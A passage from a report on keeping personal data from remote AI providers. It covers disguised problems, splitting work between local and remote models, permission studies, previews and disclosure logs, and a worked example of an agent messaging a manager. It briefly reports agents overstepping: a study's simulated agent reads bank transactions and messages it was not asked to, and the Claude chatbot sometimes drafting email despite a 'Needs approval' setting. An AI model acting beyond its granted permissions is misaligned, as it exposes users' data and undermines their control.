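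The PriCon system disguises the whole problem. In one example, a health authority has to divide scarce medical supplies among hospitals. A local model rewrites this as dividing graphics chips among computing jobs, which has the same mathematical structure. If the operation is also secret, the local model can turn the problem into a search for the cheapest route through a network. The remote model describes how to solve the disguised problem, and the local model applies the method to the real one. When both the setting and the operation were disguised, the remote model's first guess at the original problem was never right, and the local models still solved every task.

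Compared with sending the task directly, this took about seven exchanges instead of one and roughly four to five times as many tokens. A person dividing savings among several debts could use the same approach. However, Wang and colleagues point out that it doesn't suit questions whose answers depend on the subject matter, such as the effects of a medicine. It therefore can't help the user who wants to know whether her diagnosis should change her hiking plans.

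The rewriting also needs a capable local model. One of the three models used as the local model was DeepSeek V4 Flash, which another study, *AgBench*, used as its remote model.

### Doing the work on a local model

*AgBench* compares four ways of dividing 60 tasks between a local model and a remote one. The tasks include work with documents, web research, calculations and software repair. The local model was a compressed version of Qwen3.8 27B, running on a high-end PC with an RTX 5090 graphics card. The researchers marked 527 sensitive items in the task files and counted how many reached the remote model.

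| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Minutes per task | Sensitive items sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local model alone | 35 | 7.0 | 0% |
| Local model leads and asks for help | 44 | 6.8 | 22% |
| Remote model leads and delegates | 39 | 15.8 | 71% |
| Remote model alone | 50 | 2.1 | 76% |

With the local model in charge, the two models completed 9 more tasks than the local model alone, which had fallen 15 short, and sent less than a third as many sensitive items as the remote model alone. Putting the remote model in charge reduced exposure only slightly. It also took longest on the 29 tasks that all four arrangements completed, the only tasks the times cover, because the remote model gave the local one extra checks to do and waited for them. Repeated runs differed by up to six tasks, so the five-task gap between the two mixed arrangements could be chance, but the gap in exposure is too large to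 be. Yuan and colleagues divide the work differently, with a remote planner and a local agent that checks the results and protects the private values.

The shortfall depended heavily on the type of task. The local model alone completed 9 of 12 tasks with local files and matched the remote model on calculations. On complex command-line tasks, it completed 4 of 12, while the remote model completed 11. Household errands look more like the file tasks. The PC also had to run one task at a time, because the local model completed only 12 of the 60 tasks when eight ran at once.

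DeepSeek V4 Flash is not among the strongest remote models, so the gap to the best ones is probably wider. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts open-weight models about three to six months behind on the hardest agent benchmarks. But some open-weight models are too large to run at home. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) lists Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the best commercial ones, at 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to four bits each, the parameters would take up 1,400 gigabytes, more than 40 times the memory of the graphics card in *AgBench*.

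### Tasks that suit each approach

| What the agent sends | Tasks it suits | Example | What the provider still learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computed answer | questions about orderly records | which mornings are free before a deadline | the question and the result |
| An outline of files | jobs with many steps that local programs can carry out | checking a software project for exposed passwords | the kinds of files and the purpose |
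| A disguised problem | planning and dividing limited resources | paying off several debts | the structure of the problem |
| Nothing | tasks within a local model's ability | finding the next payday in a pay slip | nothing |
| The relevant text | wording, interpretation and specific advice | replying to a difficult letter | that text |

Calendars, bank statements and lists of bills are structured enough for code to compute answers from them, although AskWearables covers only fitness data. To book the heart scan, code on the laptop could find the user's free mornings and send only those, so the provider would not see who else she is meeting.

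When a task depends on exact wording, the remote model needs the original text. It can't soften the tone of a letter, translate a message or explain a clause from just a summary or a label such as "constraint". It may still need only part of the document. To answer a question about the notice period in a lease, it needs that clause and perhaps a definition from another page, but not the tenants' names or the bank details for the rent.

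The to-do list errand is harder to handle this way because no fixed calculation can decide which messages call for action, and an outline that lists forty messages as "recent" and "restricted" would be useless. A local model could read all the messages and send the remote model only the few that seem to need action. But if it missed the sister's message, the list would lack the reminder to call her, and nothing would alert the remote model or the user to the mistake.

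## Deciding one turn: defaults, permission and a worked example

An agent that keeps text on the laptop will sometimes withhold a message needed for the task, while one that sends text freely will expose things its user never meant to share. Someone has to choose which error to risk for each request. The user could decide each time or write rules once, a model could predict the user's decisions, or the developer could decide by setting defaults.

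### Predicting the user's decision

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people in the United States for *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* and removed two for invalid responses. The participants imagined they were training a future personal assistant. Each answered 20 permission questions, such as whether a tax program could have their Social Security number to retrieve last year's filing. They could choose to always share, share once, refuse once or always refuse. In five of the questions, the assistant also requested data that the task did not need.

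Every question warned participants that the assistant might collect too much, but 97% of them still shared at least one item the task didn't need. They shared such items about 78% of the time when they mistakenly thought the items were necessary, and about 38% of the time even when they recognized that they weren't. So a user's approval is poor evidence that a task needs the data.

Wu and colleagues then built a model that predicts a person's permanent decisions from their earlier ones and from those of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time. It wrongly predicted sharing for about 15% of refusals and refusal for about 15% of grants. On the quarter of requests where it was most confident, its accuracy was 94.4%. With no record of the person's decisions, its accuracy was 66.9%, which is lower than the 69.3% a program would have scored by always sharing, as 69.3% of the decisions were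 grants. The test left out answers in which the participant wanted the assistant to ask again, which are probably the hardest to predict.

A wrong refusal is easier to repair than a wrong disclosure, so a cautious developer might let the model refuse automatically but never share automatically. By these figures, the user would still have to decide roughly 64% of requests.

The recipients in the study were tools such as a bank or a travel service, and Wu and colleagues assumed that the agent itself was trustworthy. They emphasize how consistent people were within one area of life, such as entertainment. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses the data, emphasizes how much people differed from one another and how the same person would share their location with one app but not another. It concludes that a single default for everyone won't work. Both descriptions fit the data, and together they are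 a reason to learn from each user separately, which takes time and some early questions.

### Asking every time, or once in advance

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether standing rules help people supervise an agent. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised one through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget, went beyond the user's request. One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model approved some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, including access to private information.

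| | Approve every action | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Participants whose agent read private messages | 35% | 43% | 54% |
| Participants whose agent read bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 49% |

Standing rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the actions they were asked about. Participants approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. The rules also did not reliably save time when Yan included the time spent writing them.

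Fatigue alone can't explain this, because the people who approved most readily had seen fewer prompts than the group asked to approve every action. Perhaps having written a rule made them feel protected. The comparison is imperfect because Yan assigned the last participants only to the standing-rules group, and the difference from automatic review was no longer reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. The messages and bank records were also invented, so participants had less reason for caution than they would at home.

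Another approach is to let the agent decide when to ask the user. *PrivacyFlow* describes a planning system that, before the agent acts, checks what each recipient would learn. It first tries to leave a detail out, then to make it more general, then to mask it, and asks the user only if none of these is enough. The researchers tested it on 986 series, each with about six office and household tasks, and counted a series as passed if nothing leaked and the agent did at least half the work.

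The system asked in 3.1% of tasks with Gemini 3.8 Flash and in 89.4% with GPT-5.4, or more than five questions per series. When the researchers counted every approved question as a success, GPT-5.4's pass rate rose from 69.9% to 98.2%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's rose only from 75.1% to 76.4%. The larger gain is weak evidence about real users, because another model played the user and accepted most proposals, so an agent that asked about everything was almost certain to pass.

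In interviews and a survey of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that how closely people watch an agent depends on the risk, their trust in the agent, how much time they have and how tired they are. They also cared whether they could undo an action. Nobody can undo sending text to a provider, so the agent has a reason to ask the user first, but only about the few items where the answer could change the outcome.

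### Permission to read and permission to send

Permission to read a file normally includes permission to send it to the model provider. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, Claude Code needs no approval to read files. Anthropic adds that Claude Code does prompt for files outside the working folder, but on Pro, Max and Team plans a classifier answers most prompts for the user by default. Claude Code asks the user at most one question, about reading the file, and then sends whatever it reads to Anthropic with the next request. In its guidance, the University of Vermont treats reading and sending as one step, describing Claude Code's permission rules as a way to keep unapproved data from being "read and sent off the machine".

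*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found only one that lets users keep data from the provider. It also examined five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. These relied either on frequent prompts or on automatic review that users could barely see or control. For example, the Claude chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking, even with its setting on "Needs approval", and users could prevent this only by blocking the tool.

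Combining the two permissions is convenient for programmers, who expect the model to work on the files they open. It suits a personal agent less well. A program on the laptop may have to search 200 contacts to find one address, but permission to search them doesn't justify sending the other 199 to the provider.

### Previews and receipts

GAAP, which Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026) describe in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, is the exception in the review. The remote model writes a plan that refers to private data by name, such as "date of birth", and a program on the user's machine fills in the values. If the model itself must read a value, GAAP treats the provider as an outside recipient and checks whether the user has allowed the provider to receive that item. If she hasn't decided, GAAP pauses and prompts her, naming the item and the recipient. She can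 allow the disclosure once or have GAAP save her answer.

On 100 tasks, remembering answers cut questions from 3.8 to 1.5 per task. About half of the questions concerned the model provider. Eighty of the tasks were variations on the other 20, so an ordinary user, whose tasks repeat less, would probably be spared fewer questions. GAAP blocked all the attacks in the researchers' tests, but took 188 seconds per task on two standard benchmarks, compared with 28 for an unprotected agent. It also doesn't protect anything the user types into the instruction.

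GAAP's stored permissions link an item to a recipient but don't record a purpose. If a user lets the provider see her clinic letter to explain it, and GAAP stores that permission, the provider can also receive the letter when she asks for help with a message to her manager. The "once" option avoids this. Permissions can also be narrower. In *AC4A* (2026), a user can type that the agent may see her calendar for July, and the system turns this into a formal permission for her to review. The same method could limit access to a single morning. Users have to watch for overlaps, because removing one permission has no effect if another covers the same data.

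GAAP's question is a basic preview of what is about to leave the machine. A file name is a weak preview because "clinic_letter.pdf" doesn't show that the letter mentions her father. A better preview would show the text after filtering, alongside the recipient and the terms.

GAAP also keeps a disclosure log that lists each item, its recipient, the time and the values sent. Google's developer logs can serve the same purpose for a user who owns the project. The user can't take back text that has been sent, but can correct a default after seeing what it let through, or ask the right company to delete the data. The log also contains private details, so it should stay on the laptop.

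### An order of questions

The following order for deciding a single turn combines contextual integrity's focus on who receives what information, the legal test of necessity, and measurements of how much context models can do without. No single source proposes this order.

1. Can the laptop do the job well enough without the remote model?
2. Does the model need this item for this instruction?
3. Would a less revealing form do, such as a computed answer, a general description or a placeholder?
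4. Whose information is it, and what would that person expect?
5. Do the provider's terms fit the purpose?
6. If the answer is still unclear, what does the user want, once she has seen the exact text?

Afterwards, the agent records what it sent.

An item has to pass every test, so the order mainly affects how much work the decision takes. The necessity test comes early because it removes most items before anyone has to judge what a father or a colleague would expect. It also largely avoids the problem of setting one default for people with different preferences. People disagree about sharing their health information, but few would object if an agent withheld a contact list the model didn't need. A developer can therefore withhold unneeded items by default for everyone and let each user decide about sensitive items the task needs.

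The user can answer the fifth question once, when she picks an account, and again only if the terms change. The second and third questions have to be answered on the laptop, because asking them anywhere else would disclose the item.

### Late on Thursday

Suppose the user has booked the scan at the heart clinic and says to her agent, "Tell my manager I'll be late on Thursday, I have a scan at nine." The agent can access her memory profile, a week of her calendar, her email thread with the manager, the clinic's letter and her contact list. A small local model could probably write such a short message, so only the email would have to leave the laptop. But suppose she has only a remote model, whose provider processes requests to answer them and check for misuse, deletes them after 30 days and does not train on them.

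All the token counts here are invented. "Before" means that the agent sends everything within reach.

| Item | Does the model need it? | Less revealing form | Whose information? | Do the terms fit? | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her instruction | yes | "appointment" for "scan" | hers | yes | 20 | 20 |
| Memory profile | no, but a note on style helps | that note alone | hers, her sister's, her husband's | yes, for the note | 1,500 | 15 |
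| Week's calendar | no, but a clash on Thursday morning is useful | the clash alone | hers and her colleagues' | yes, for the clash | 900 | 20 |
| Email thread | no | none | hers, the manager's, other colleagues' | does not matter | 3,500 | 0 |
| Clinic letter | no | none | hers and her father's | does not matter | 800 | 0 |
| Contact list | no, only the laptop needs the address | the label MANAGER | 200 people's | yes, for the label | 6,000 | 5 |
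| Total | | | | | 12,720 | 60 |

The turn could take two requests. The first contains the instruction, the note that she likes short messages, and a list of things the laptop can look up. The model responds with lookups for the manager's address and any clash on Thursday morning. Ordinary code finds both, and the second request adds only the label MANAGER and the fact that they have a meeting at 9:30. The model writes the message. The laptop then fills in the name and address and attaches the email to the existing thread, which the model never needs to read.

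The 60 tokens are less than half a percent of the original 12,720. A real agent would probably not have opened everything, so the usual saving would be smaller. Both totals also leave out the text that the second request repeats, as well as the standing instructions and tool descriptions, which may add thousands of tokens to every request.

The agent also has to decide whether to tell the manager about the scan. The user mentioned it, but she may have been explaining herself to the agent without meaning to tell her employer. "I have an appointment at nine" is true and reveals less, so it is the better draft. The agent should show her the email before sending it, as the computer science students who tried OpenClaw strongly preferred. She can then change the wording herself, so the agent doesn't need to ask a separate question.

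### The same turn under other terms

Two other sets of terms show how much depends on the provider. Under the first, the provider may train on the text, as with a consumer account whose user allows training. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, even if the user refuses, the company may use conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its safeguards team. Under the second, the model runs on isolated hardware.

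The user's next instruction is "Explain this clinic letter to me." The model now needs most of the letter, because she wants its wording explained. Removing the identifying details shortens it only from 800 tokens to perhaps 700. The other four sources are still unnecessary, so the total, including 10 tokens for the instruction, falls from 12,710 to 710.

| Item | Training allowed | Limited retention | Hardware isolation |
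|---|---|---|---|
| **Message to the manager** | | | |
| The word "scan" in the instruction | replace with "appointment" | send | send |
| Style note and calendar clash | keep back | send | send |
| Email thread, clinic letter, other contacts | keep back | keep back | keep back |
| **Explanation of the letter** | | | |
| Diagnosis, medicines and the clinic's advice | ask first | send | send |
| Father's heart attack | keep back | send as "a close relative" | send |
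| Names, reference number, booking link | keep back | keep back | keep back |
| Profile, calendar, email thread, contacts | keep back | keep back | keep back |

Better terms never justify sending the contact list, because the model has no use for it. They matter for items that the task needs or that would improve the result. If the terms allow training, the style note and the clash stay on the laptop, because a slightly better email is a weak reason for letting a company train its next model on even minor details. The message is then about 25 tokens long.

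The letter is a harder case because removing the diagnosis would leave little to explain. The user clearly allowed the agent to read the letter by pointing to it. Under limited retention, the agent can reasonably treat this as permission to send it too, provided she knows the model is remote, which a preview can ensure the first time. Training is a separate use that her instruction doesn't cover, so the agent should ask. People readily approved requests in both permission studies, so she would probably say yes quickly to a bare "Send this letter?" A more useful question would offer alternatives, such as turning training off first, using an account that excludes it, or accepting a less reliable explanation from a local model.

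Some of these answers are debatable. A person might call the style note necessary because she dislikes editing drafts, while someone who interprets data minimization more strictly would leave it out under any terms. The legal test of necessity allows both views.

The user and her father might disagree about whether the sentence on his heart attack is hers to share. Doctors record family history in a patient's own file, so she could reasonably think it is. Her father might answer that he told only her and her doctor. Writing "a close relative" instead is an imperfect compromise, because the provider may still guess who it is. The exact wording seems acceptable on isolated hardware, although a cautious user would still remove it in case the software has a flaw.

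People will also differ about letting the provider store a diagnosis for 30 days to check for misuse. Someone who wants the letter explained today may accept this, while someone who could lose her job over her condition may prefer to wait and ask the clinic. If the agent asks each person once and applies the answer to later medical letters, it won't have to ask again until the terms change.
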